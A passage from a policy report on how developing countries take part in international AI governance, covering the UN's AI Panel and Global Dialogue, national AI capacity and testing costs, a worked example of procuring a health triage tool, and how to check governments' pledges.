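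On paper this is one of the most equal arrangements in the field, since each participating body has one vote regardless of the size of its country's AI industry. Countries are less equal in their ability to take part. A national standards body pays annual fees, which rise with the size of the economy, and has to find experts who can attend meetings and revise technical text for several years. In rich countries, companies often pay for this because they want standards that suit their products. A country with no such companies has to use public money or send no experts.

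By the time a draft reaches the final vote, its structure and main definitions are hard to change. A body that votes but sent nobody to the working groups that wrote the draft can do little except accept or reject it.

### How the UN chose its Panel

The UN Panel has the most elaborate selection process of any of these bodies. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people. He had to consider expertise, geography, gender and countries' different levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

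More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Assembly a single list of 40. Governments could nominate people, but they could only approve or reject the final list as a whole.

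On 12 February 2026, the United Nations General Assembly held a recorded vote on appointing the artificial intelligence panel, at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no position. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

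The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions that included a large state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held. The Group of 77 (2026) had wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection with regional and academic diversity.

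The 40 members come from all five UN regional groups. No more than two may share a nationality, so the Panel must include at least 20 nationalities, but most UN member states will have no national on it. The resolution also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, so none speaks for a government.

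### What the Panel may say

The Panel produces one summary report a year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects when it thinks they are needed. Its mandate excludes military AI, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore report that a certain kind of test misses dangerous behaviour, or that a law reduced a harm in the countries that tried it, but it may not tell governments which tests to require or which laws to pass. According to Tanner and colleagues, Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies when they presented the preliminary report in Geneva, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence.

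In practice, the line between findings and advice is hard to draw. On 22 November 2026 the Panel published a brief on building AI capacity that highlights the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is a finding about what works, but most ministries would read it as advice.

Governments have no say in the wording of the Panel's reports. They can only give their views when the co-chairs update the General Assembly, up to twice a year. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which lets a small island state argue over a sentence but also lets an oil exporter weaken one. The General Assembly gave up this approval stage for the AI panel in exchange for more scientific independence. How well that serves developing countries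 depends on whether the Panel's 40 members consider their interests. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would at least let outsiders check whether they do.

### Universal membership: the UN Dialogue

Companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in the Dialogue alongside governments. The 163 national delegations at the first session included six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers, and over 3,000 people attended in all, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

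Other counts are higher. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries. The legal scholars cite the UN's FAQ, so the UN seems to have lowered its count later. The lower figures also match those in CADE's report on the official summary and are probably more accurate. On any of these counts, about 20 to 30 member states did not attend.

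Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because UNESCO's members had all adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The figure probably comes from the 118 states that had joined none of the seven selective initiatives in 2024. If so, most of those states came to Geneva, which is still a real change in attendance.

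Accounts also differ on whether the United States took part. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) criticises its absence, while Tanner and colleagues name Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, as its speaker. The United States did attend, but it sent a fairly junior official to a meeting that other countries treated as a matter for ministers.

The programme had 12 official sessions. So many states signed up to make statements that these ran into the second day. The discussions followed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI; unequal access and capacity; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. A government and a non-government participant co-chaired each theme. Before the session, the organisers collected 1,532 written submissions, more than half of them from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta.

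In the submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. This differs from the usual split between rich and poor countries. The governments that attend these meetings may therefore care less about safety than the researchers and campaigners in their own countries do.

### What the Group of 77 asked for

The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, changed its requests little over the year before the Dialogue. When the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group, asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries", strong support for capacity-building and respect for sovereignty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At consultations in April 2026, the Group added that developing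 countries would need help with travel. Uruguay then delivered the Group's statement in Geneva.

Speaking as a bloc gives weight to countries that have no AI specialist to send, but a joint statement leaves out whatever its members disagree about. The Group's Geneva statement made no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom, according to legal scholars at EJIL:Talk!. Uruguay's delegation delivered that statement and also a national one, which called for AI grounded in human rights law. Anyone who read only the bloc's text would miss this part of Uruguay's position.

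The statements did share a demand for access to AI and the ability to govern it. The legal scholars think this is the theme on which the UN could deliver commitments. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the underlying assumption that more access is always good, because it leaves out who profits when a poor country adopts a risky technology.

### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

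In the UN's programme, this phrase was the title of a 90-minute plenary near the end of the second day, in which speakers compared messages from the earlier sessions. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treats it as a proposal for how the UN should work from now on. The UN would connect the many existing initiatives and let small coalitions move ahead on particular problems, without becoming a regulator itself.

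Costa Rica suggested that countries reach what it called "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. They would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, similar documentation, compatible incident-reporting systems, and ways to test models in many languages. A developer in a small country could then show that its product meets several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each.

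This approach could help a firm that has to follow European rules, and it doesn't need the agreement of the United States or China. But without their agreement it does little about frontier AI, and Chatham House accepts that it cannot bind either country.

### The summary, and why it binds nobody

In place of a negotiated text, the Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary in their own names and published it after the session. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

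- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

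Safe AI was one of the meeting's four themes, yet none of these points is about testing advanced models or keeping them under control. This gives some support to the worry that a universal forum will pay less attention to severe risks. But the format may also be a reason, since two co-chairs looking for common ground among more than 160 delegations will tend to leave out the subjects that are hardest to agree on.

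The United Nations defends the lack of negotiation as a way to let every country take part on an equal footing. This is partly right, because a small delegation can make its point without having to defend a paragraph in late-night talks against a team of lawyers. But no government has to respond to the point or act on it. Aneja and Gupta add that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that many of the harms under discussion were already well documented.

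The co-chairs of the 2027 session, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. This would be the first text from the process that all UN members could negotiate, though it would still not be binding. The same review may decide whether the Dialogue continues. Participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that only one more session is currently certain.

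### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley of Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica says the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to apply these measures.

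The legal ambition is small. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" and described something that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models, because without a treaty or regulation, independent evaluators could examine a frontier model only if its developer, or the developer's government, allowed it.

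The call also cannot open talks by itself, because only member states can do that. About 150 people were expected in Bridgetown or online, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His deadline falls in November 2027, a few months after the second Dialogue, so the consultations on common understandings look like the natural place to begin talks. Whether governments use them for that will depend on the new co-chairs, the next Secretary-General and how strongly the United States objects.

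### Where each forum stands

The table compares the forums across the four stages. The last column covers what each forum itself produces, such as a report or a standard.

| Forum | Who is present | Who speaks | Who drafts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Guests of the host | Guests | Mainly the host | Each government, by signing or refusing |
| Evaluation Network | Ten members | Members | Members | Members, by consensus |
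| International AI Safety Report | Nominees of 30 governments and three organisations | Nominees, as commenters | The chair and writers | The chair and writers |
| Council of Europe convention | 57 negotiating states and the EU | The same | The same | Each state, by ratifying; later the parties |
| ISO/IEC standards | National bodies that join the committee | Participating and observing members | Experts in working groups | Participating members, by vote |
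| UN Panel | 40 individuals | The 40 | The 40 | The 40; the General Assembly only appoints them |
| UN Dialogue | Any UN member | Any state on the speakers' list | Two co-chairs | Nobody until the 2027 consultations |

The forums that admit the most countries generally let them decide the least. The ISO/IEC committee is a partial exception, since it is fairly open and its members vote on texts that can end up in contracts and law. A developing country that can afford only one kind of seat might do better there than at a summit, at least if it has an engineer who can work on it for several years.

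Governments can also act outside any forum by controlling access to their own markets. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, gave an example at the press briefing in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. People had been able to use the AI system Grok to undress women and girls in photographs. According to Baerbock, India responded that such an app could not operate in its market, and the feature was soon disabled. Mottley wants a similar power for small states. In Bridgetown she said that a buyer's ability to shut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of the sale. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, compared with more than 1.4 billion in India, so a developer that didn't like the condition could choose not to sell there.

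### Travel money

The founding resolution only encourages governments, companies and foundations to help pay for travel by delegates from developing countries through voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The United Nations lists four contributors for the Geneva session: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll) and the Slovak foreign ministry. Slovakia is the only government among them. The list does not include the amounts given or the number of people helped.

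The Heinrich Böll Foundation's scheme paid for each civil society expert's international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. Three nights cover a two-day meeting, but not the rest of that week's events.

Switzerland has a broader scheme that reduces lodging costs for visiting delegates with limited means. It has supported 10,932 delegates for 75,589 hotel nights so far, about seven each, according to CAGI's *Accommodation Support for visiting delegates* (2026). These figures cover international meetings in Geneva on every subject, and nobody has separated out the share for AI. They suggest that steady public funding can reach thousands of people, which one-off donations for a single meeting are unlikely to do.

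### Visas and languages

Researchers and campaigners often have trouble getting visas, while officials on government business usually don't. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, whose consulates refused close to half of the short-stay applications made in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal in 2024, compared with about 15 percent worldwide, according to European Commission statistics. A refused applicant can miss the meeting after paying for the visa application and documents.

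A visa support letter from the organisers can help, but not everyone can get one. For its own AI summit, held in Geneva in the same week as the Dialogue, the ITU gives these letters only to employees of its member organisations, according to its page *Is there visa support available and what is the process*. A small African charity that works on AI is unlikely to be a member. The second Dialogue moves to New York, where more small states have permanent missions than in Geneva. That should help governments, but other visitors will need American visas instead.

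The UN interprets its main meetings into its six official languages, but technical committees and expert networks mostly draft in English. A delegate who follows English well may still struggle to propose a better definition of "robustness" in a fast discussion. Language is therefore a bigger barrier in drafting than in a plenary, where delegates can read out a prepared statement.

### Small delegations and parallel meetings

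In July 2026 three large events took place at one Geneva conference centre in the same week, as the IPU had told parliaments in *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026). The Dialogue's second day was also the first day of the ITU's AI for Good summit and the second day of a UN forum on the information society. The Dialogue alone had 59 side events and up to two thematic discussions at the same time.

Holding the events together saves money because one plane ticket covers all three, but it also favours countries that can send several people. A delegation of six can cover every session and still have someone free to talk to other governments. A single delegate from a ministry in Malawi has to choose between the session on safety and the one on capacity, and may miss both if the minister's turn to speak falls at the same time. The organisers say they designed the programme with smaller delegations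 in mind, and limiting parallel discussions to two is better for them than running more at once.

Participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva asked for more openness about how the Dialogue's agenda is set and what happens to submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative. Aneja and Gupta propose going further, with regular regional meetings that have their own funding and a formal role in setting priorities. Delegates could travel to many of these meetings more cheaply, and a government with one AI specialist could do part of its work before the main session opened.

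## The capacity a country needs to take part

To judge whether a proposed rule on AI testing would work in its own country, a government needs people who have used or tested AI systems, the equipment to do so, and regulators who can act on what they find. A government that can pay to send a delegate to Geneva may still have nobody who can make that judgment. Many developing countries lack most of these people and resources, though the gaps vary widely between countries.

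### Five tiers of AI maturity

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), Guterres proposed a scale for comparing countries and used it to match them with suitable kinds of finance for AI capacity.

| Tier | What a country has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Very little | A strategy or a plan to carry it out, expertise, reliable power and internet, structured data, investment |
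| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government; pilots in health, education or farming | Larger computing resources, consistent regulation, interest from private companies |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, stronger universities, some start-ups | Consistent data across sectors, funding for start-ups, wide use of AI in the economy |
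| 3: AI-enabled | Stable power, a skilled workforce, wide use of AI | The hardware, research and skills to train large models |
| 4: AI developers | Its own foundation models and large computing capacity | Nothing basic, but it still needs other countries' data and markets |

The descriptions include no numerical thresholds, so two analysts could reasonably put the same country in different tiers. Guterres expected the two lowest tiers to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. Together these groups include 92 UN members.

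To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible capacity". This means some skills, computing power and data, the ability to reuse models that others have trained, a national strategy and some international collaboration. He also recommended a national AI centre to manage shared equipment, run training and follow international rules. He expected the package to be about the same size everywhere at first. If so, it will cost far more per person in Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, than in Ethiopia, with more than 100 million.

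Guterres described tier 1 countries as able to take part effectively in international talks on AI governance, and wrote that a basic level of technical capability would let every country help develop norms and standards. This is plausible, because an official who has commissioned a chatbot test in a local language knows roughly what it cost and what went wrong, and can object when a draft rule assumes such tests are cheap.

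But he offered no evidence that countries begin to influence texts once they reach tier 1. The Democratic Republic of Congo would probably be in the lowest tier, but its foreign minister still made a clear case at the Security Council. Speaking takes much less technical knowledge than drafting.

### How many countries have a strategy

In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations. Among the least developed countries, the figure was 84 percent. These countries have 1.2 billion people, according to Maharaj in *A Call to Turn Artificial Intelligence into a Development Asset*.

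These figures are probably too high now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, lists new strategies in countries including Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. More than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. In July 2025, Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with a strategy or draft policy, six of them least developed countries: Benin, Ethiopia, Lesotho, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. Even so, eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reports that less than one third of developing countries have a strategy.

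An AI strategy is also a weak sign of capacity, because a consultant can write one for a ministry that employs nobody who understands AI. Stanford HAI warns that its data cover what governments have published, not what they have done. Guterres noted that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out.

### Computing power and electricity

Less than half the population of low-income countries had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. About a quarter used the internet in 2024, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries. Three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts.

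The chips that run AI are even more unevenly spread. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the world's clusters of these chips and China 15 percent. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models.

Public investment follows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI counted AI supercomputers that governments owned or backed by 2025:

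| Region | State-backed AI supercomputers |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

This count includes only machines big enough to train advanced models and leaves out private clusters, which make up most of the world's large-scale AI computing. Counts of ordinary data centres are less useful. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) gives Africa about 260 and the United States 4,438, but elsewhere cites more than 5,400 for the United States. Such counts also treat a small server room and a giant AI campus as one data centre each.

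A country can help govern AI without owning a supercomputer, because it can rent chips in other countries over the internet. Dias puts the price on Google's cloud service at about $500 a month for the weakest chips and $64,000 for the most powerful. A country that lacks chips for testing therefore mainly lacks money. Electricity is a harder problem, because a rural clinic needs a reliable local supply, which a ministry can't rent from abroad.

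### Skilled people and emigration

The shortage of skills starts long before university. In sub-Saharan Africa, more than 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text in 2022, according to the World Bank. AI courses for adults will not quickly make up for this gap in basic schooling.

Some of the people who do get through then emigrate. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, but it includes researchers from rich countries, so it doesn't measure poorer countries' losses. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, the main destination, has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Some who would once have moved there may now be staying at home, but others may be going to Switzerland or Singapore, which have the most AI researchers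 and developers per person.

A ministry needs top researchers less than it needs someone who can read a technical report, write requirements for a supplier and tell when a test proves less than the supplier claims. The training organisation AI Safety Asia has taught Indonesian officials through a two-day course for directors and a four-day course for the senior managers who carry out policy. Courses this short can teach officials which questions to ask, but learning to run an evaluation takes much longer.

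### Data in local languages

Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, and India has 22 official ones. The Evaluation Network's joint test covered ten languages. Most of the others have no good set of test questions, let alone enough text to train a model.

To measure one effect of this, World Bank researchers asked four leading AI models about 20 public services, from taxes to public safety, in 166 countries. Countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a scale where most scores fell between 6 and 10, even after the researchers allowed for income and other differences. The gap is small, and the test covered only information about public services, so a model could do well on it and still give dangerous medical advice in Chichewa.

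Governments hold a lot of the missing text in court files, land records and clinic registers, but much of it is on paper. In a World Bank survey answered by 57 governments, poor or unavailable data was the most common barrier to using AI. Generative AI has made it far cheaper to turn scanned pages into usable data, so this gap may close faster than the others. In Malawi, the World Bank is working with the government and local media companies on a national language library.

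Privacy law can also be an obstacle. Dias describes a Kenyan research organisation, AICE Africa, that had to use expensive methods to keep data on local devices because Kenya's data protection law and other countries' rules limited what it could transfer. Removing names and other identifying details might have protected people nearly as well for much less money.

### Regulators, lawyers and negotiators

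A country can act against an AI product without an AI law. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to identify them, and Senegal's regulator refused a company permission to monitor its staff with facial recognition. The Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block the AI system Grok in January 2026. It lifted the ban five days later, after Grok's developer strengthened its safeguards.

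Regulators like these are short of money. The World Bank found that 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. They also face companies that can leave, as Meta said it might do after a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against it in 2025. Enforcement can fail in rich countries too. Italy has still not collected a €20 million fine that its regulator imposed on the American company Clearview AI in 2022.

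Officials who follow international talks are harder to count, and nobody publishes the number for each country. The World Bank advises developing countries to join UN talks and AI summits, work with their neighbours, follow the Council of Europe's convention, cooperate on enforcement and help write technical standards. This advice is sensible for Brazil, but following it could occupy every digital policy official in a small state. Only a third of the members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI come from developing countries.

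Governments also negotiate some of the most important clauses in talks that AI officials don't attend. Digital trade agreements increasingly forbid governments from demanding a company's source code or algorithms. A trade ministry that accepts such a clause may take away a regulator's power to inspect an AI system, years before the regulator needs it. To prevent this, the government needs at least one person who understands both trade and AI and sees the draft in time to change it.

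### What it takes to check a frontier model

AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and reporting the result to those who rely on the system. A government that can't do this has to trust the developer or another government. Dias drew on interviews with 20 people who do this work in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia.

A tester first needs access to the model. Developers of closed models usually sell access through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, which is enough to test what ordinary users will see. To test a model before release, or with its safeguards off, the tester needs the developer's consent, and a small country has little to offer in return. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published). But a finished product also includes instructions and filters that change how the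 model behaves, so testers have to check the product as well.

Access to AI models and the computing power to test them can be expensive. Testers at Stanford ran 30 language models through 42 scenarios, which took more than 17 million queries. They paid $38,001 for access to the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of chip time on the open ones. A ministry with one question about one model would need only a small fraction of this money and computing.

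A country also needs test questions that fit it, and translation alone doesn't provide them. A standard American test for bias covers race, religion, disability and several other categories but leaves out caste, so it misses a major form of discrimination in India. To adapt it, Indian evaluators checked every question template by hand, added new ones, had people review them, translated them into seven languages and checked the translations. They also had to design new scores before they could run the test. Separately, the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others, who wrote about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

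The computing power needed to test a model depends largely on whether the model is open or closed. Testing a medium or large open model takes about four to eight advanced chips, and a very large one can take dozens. With a closed model, the developer's machines do most of the computing, so the tester may need little more than a good internet connection and a budget. A shortage of local chips is therefore less of an obstacle to testing closed frontier models than open ones.

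Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle. A full assessment draws on expertise in machine learning, statistics, law, social science and the field where people will use the system. Free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Anthropic can automate parts of the work, but someone still has to decide what to test and whether the result matters.

Finally, a country needs to be able to act on what it finds. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act met a strong diplomatic backlash, including threats of tariffs and other trade measures, because it applies to foreign companies. Most developing countries, Dias adds, could not withstand similar pressure. American privacy law can also stop companies from handing over users' messages to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the two governments have a suitable agreement.

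Where technical tests are too difficult, Dias suggests that governments start by checking a company's risk management against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. This is a reasonable first step and takes less equipment, but a company can follow good procedures and still sell a model that fails in Kiswahili.

### Testing bodies in developing countries

India and Kenya are the clearest examples of developing countries with an official role in AI testing. In January 2025, India announced an AI safety institute, set up as a network of universities and research bodies rather than a central laboratory. Kenya joined the Evaluation Network and took part in its joint test. China also has a dedicated body, but the country's ability to test frontier AI comes much more from the companies that build it there.

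India's and Kenya's bodies appear to have published much less on frontier models than Britain's institute has. Money is part of the reason. Dias compares initial public funding for AI safety work in six places:

| Place | Funding (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States | 82 million |
| United Kingdom | 65 million |
| European Union | 51 million |
| Canada | 36.5 million |
| Brazil | 7 million |
| India | 2 million |

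The comparison is rough because the sums may cover different periods and kinds of work. But even if the figures were off by a lot, India would still be far behind Canada, which has a small fraction of India's population.

In many other developing countries, non-governmental groups or foreign agencies do much of this work. Germany's development agency helped pilot a method for assessing AI risks in six settings in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The UN Development Programme examined what Malawi would need to adopt AI responsibly, including skills, computing power and safe testing, according to its *Seeing Around the Bend*. This kind of help can stop when a grant ends.

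Some governments have also tried regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A study of six of them, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, found that they were most useful for teaching officials how AI systems work. The World Bank reports that similar schemes for financial technology have cost between about $25,000 and more than $1 million each.

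### A triage tool, from offer to incident report

Suppose a foreign company offers an AI triage tool to the health ministry of a least developed country. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the tool marks the patient as urgent or able to wait. The country has far too few doctors, so the offer is attractive. The steps in this example largely follow the World Bank's advice on buying and monitoring AI.

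1. The company proposes a free pilot in two hospitals, and a donor buys the tablets. Because the ministry isn't spending anything, its procurement staff never look at the deal. Within a year the tool contains thousands of records and local settings that the ministry would lose by changing supplier. In practice it has chosen the company before it signs a contract.

2. The ministry should then ask how the company built the tool. A standard summary called a model card lists the data that went into training. If most of it came from adults in European hospitals, the tool may be poor at spotting severe malaria in children. The ministry can demand the card even if it has no AI experts, but it needs someone who will notice what is missing from it.

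3. Before any test, the ministry has to set a pass mark. A sensible one is that the tool should miss fewer urgent cases than nurses do now. If the hospitals keep their records on paper and nobody has measured how often nurses miss an urgent case, the ministry has no baseline, and the company can suggest a pass mark that suits its product.

4. The tool needs a trial on local patients. Suppose the company says that it misses 5 percent of urgent cases, and the ministry wants a good chance of finding out if the local figure is really 10 percent. Doctors would need to review about 200 urgent cases. If one patient in ten is urgent, that means checking about 2,000 patients, and doctors are exactly what the country is short of. A smaller trial could easily miss a tool that fails twice as often as the company says.

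5. A lawyer has to negotiate the contract. The ministry needs the right to export its data, a warning before the company changes the underlying model, and a duty on the company to report faults it finds elsewhere. If the ministry has no lawyer who knows this field, it will probably sign the company's standard terms.

6. Nurses start to use the tool in more hospitals. When the power or the internet fails, they go back to paper, and some of them are out of practice. Others trust the tool so much that they stop examining patients it marks as able to wait. The ministry won't know about either problem unless it has budgeted for people to visit the hospitals.

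7. Six months later the company installs a newer model. The share of patients marked urgent falls from 12 to 8 percent. This could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cases. A simple alert would show the change, but the donor paid only for the launch, so nobody is responsible for watching the numbers.

8. The tool marks a child with severe malaria as able to wait, and the child dies. A nurse suspects the tool. She needs a form to fill in, an office that will read it, and a regulator that can demand the company's logs and suspend the product. If there is no such regulator, her report gets no further than the hospital director. Hospitals in other countries keep using the same tool and never hear about the death.

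The World Bank's survey suggests that many governments would have trouble with the items in the middle of this list. Of the low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered, 80 percent either had no way to evaluate their AI systems or had only a basic one, such as counting users. The sample included only 24 such countries. Governments that answer surveys about AI are probably better prepared than those that don't, so the true share may be higher.

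The ministry can't rely much on published research either. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care.

These steps depend mostly on records, doctors' time, a lawyer and a few permanent staff, and hardly any need advanced chips. Refusing the tool can also be unsafe, because nurses without it miss urgent cases too, perhaps more often. The ministry can't tell whether using the tool or refusing it is worse.

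Several ministries could share one trial or buy the tool together, as poorer countries already do with vaccines. Costa Rica proposed compatible incident reports at the UN Dialogue. These would also have helped at the last step, by warning the other hospitals.

### Should capacity come before seats?

Cai and Guan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that the basis of inclusive governance is "capability provision", not "seats at the table". They write that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories and much harder to enable them to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and get computing power.

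The triage example supports them. A seat at a summit would not have given the ministry a baseline or a lawyer, and the official who might have organised the trial could have been away attending it.

The weakness of this view is that it doesn't say when a country has enough capacity to take part. Any country could use more, and the UN's tiers have no clear thresholds. Governments that want to keep a forum small could keep telling other countries that they aren't ready.

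Seats can also affect which capacity gets funded. Guterres's list of minimum AI capacity includes skills, computing power, data and models, but it doesn't list testing or enforcement separately. Dias wants assurance to be a core part of the proposed Global Fund on AI, but someone has to argue for that where the money is allocated. Donors may prefer to fund a data centre, which is visible and which their own companies can build, rather than an evaluator's salary for ten years.

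Guterres seems to have accepted this point, since he proposed a steering committee that would include representatives of the countries receiving the money. He used the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model. Its board includes donors, governments that carry out its programmes, and people from affected communities.

The World Bank urges developing countries to build capacity at home and take part abroad at the same time, because others are writing the international rules now. Wiaterek and colleagues also treat the two as joint foundations for innovation. Taking part can teach skills too, as Kenya's evaluators presumably found when they worked with more experienced teams on the joint test.

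Direct evidence for either side is scarce, and whether seats or expertise should come first probably depends on the kind of seat. A Malawian health official doesn't need to know how a language model works to tell a funding committee that nurses need test questions in Chichewa, but she would need an engineer beside her to rewrite a definition in an ISO draft. It makes sense to give countries seats on funding committees straight away. A seat in technical drafting is of little use without an expert to fill it, so it should come with money to pay for one.

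## How to tell whether a pledge has been kept

Rich governments have promised many times to help pay for this kind of expertise. Whether anyone can check such a promise depends largely on its wording. A government that says it will "support AI capacity in developing countries" can later claim that almost anything it did, even giving a speech, kept the promise. If it says it will pay ten AI testers in Malawi from January 2027 to December 2029 and publish the accounts, an auditor can check whether it paid all ten for the full three years.

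Five questions help to tell these two kinds of promise apart:

- Who must act? If a text assigns a task to "the international community", no particular government can fail at it.
- What must they do? The answer could be a sum of money, a law or a number of people to train. "Promote" and "encourage" leave it open.
- By when? Without a date, nobody can tell a late promise from a broken one.
- Who checks? A good checker can see the evidence and has nothing to lose from a bad result.
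- What follows a failure? Under a contract, it may be a fine. For most international pledges, it is embarrassment at worst.

Nobody can properly test a pledge unless it specifies who will do what, and by when. If it does, outsiders with enough time and access to the records can test it, even if nobody has been assigned to check it and there is no consequence for breaking it.

### Outputs and outcomes

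An output is what an institution produces, such as a report, a course or a meeting. An outcome is the change the output was meant to bring about. For the health ministry with the AI triage tool, a course for its procurement staff would be an output, and fewer missed cases of severe malaria would be an outcome. The course could fail to lead to that outcome if, for example, the staff change jobs or the minister signs the contract anyway.

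Institutions prefer to promise outputs rather than outcomes, partly for good reasons. A UN office can guarantee that it will publish a report, but not that investors will act on it. Outcomes also take years to appear, have many causes, and can't be measured without a baseline, which many poor countries lack. But treating a finished output as evidence of the outcome is a mistake. At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, the South Centre called for a move to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes".

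### Objective 5.9 on the UN's tracker

The UN runs a public tracker for the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement from September 2024, and its annexes. The Global Digital Compact is one of the annexes. One of the tracker's pages, the UN's *Objective 5.9*, covers money for AI capacity. The objective has two parts, and they do very differently on the five questions:

| Question | Increase investment in AI capacity | Develop financing options |
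|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody by name, though the text mentions companies and philanthropy | The Secretary-General |
| What must they do? | Invest more, with no amount | Submit options to the General Assembly |
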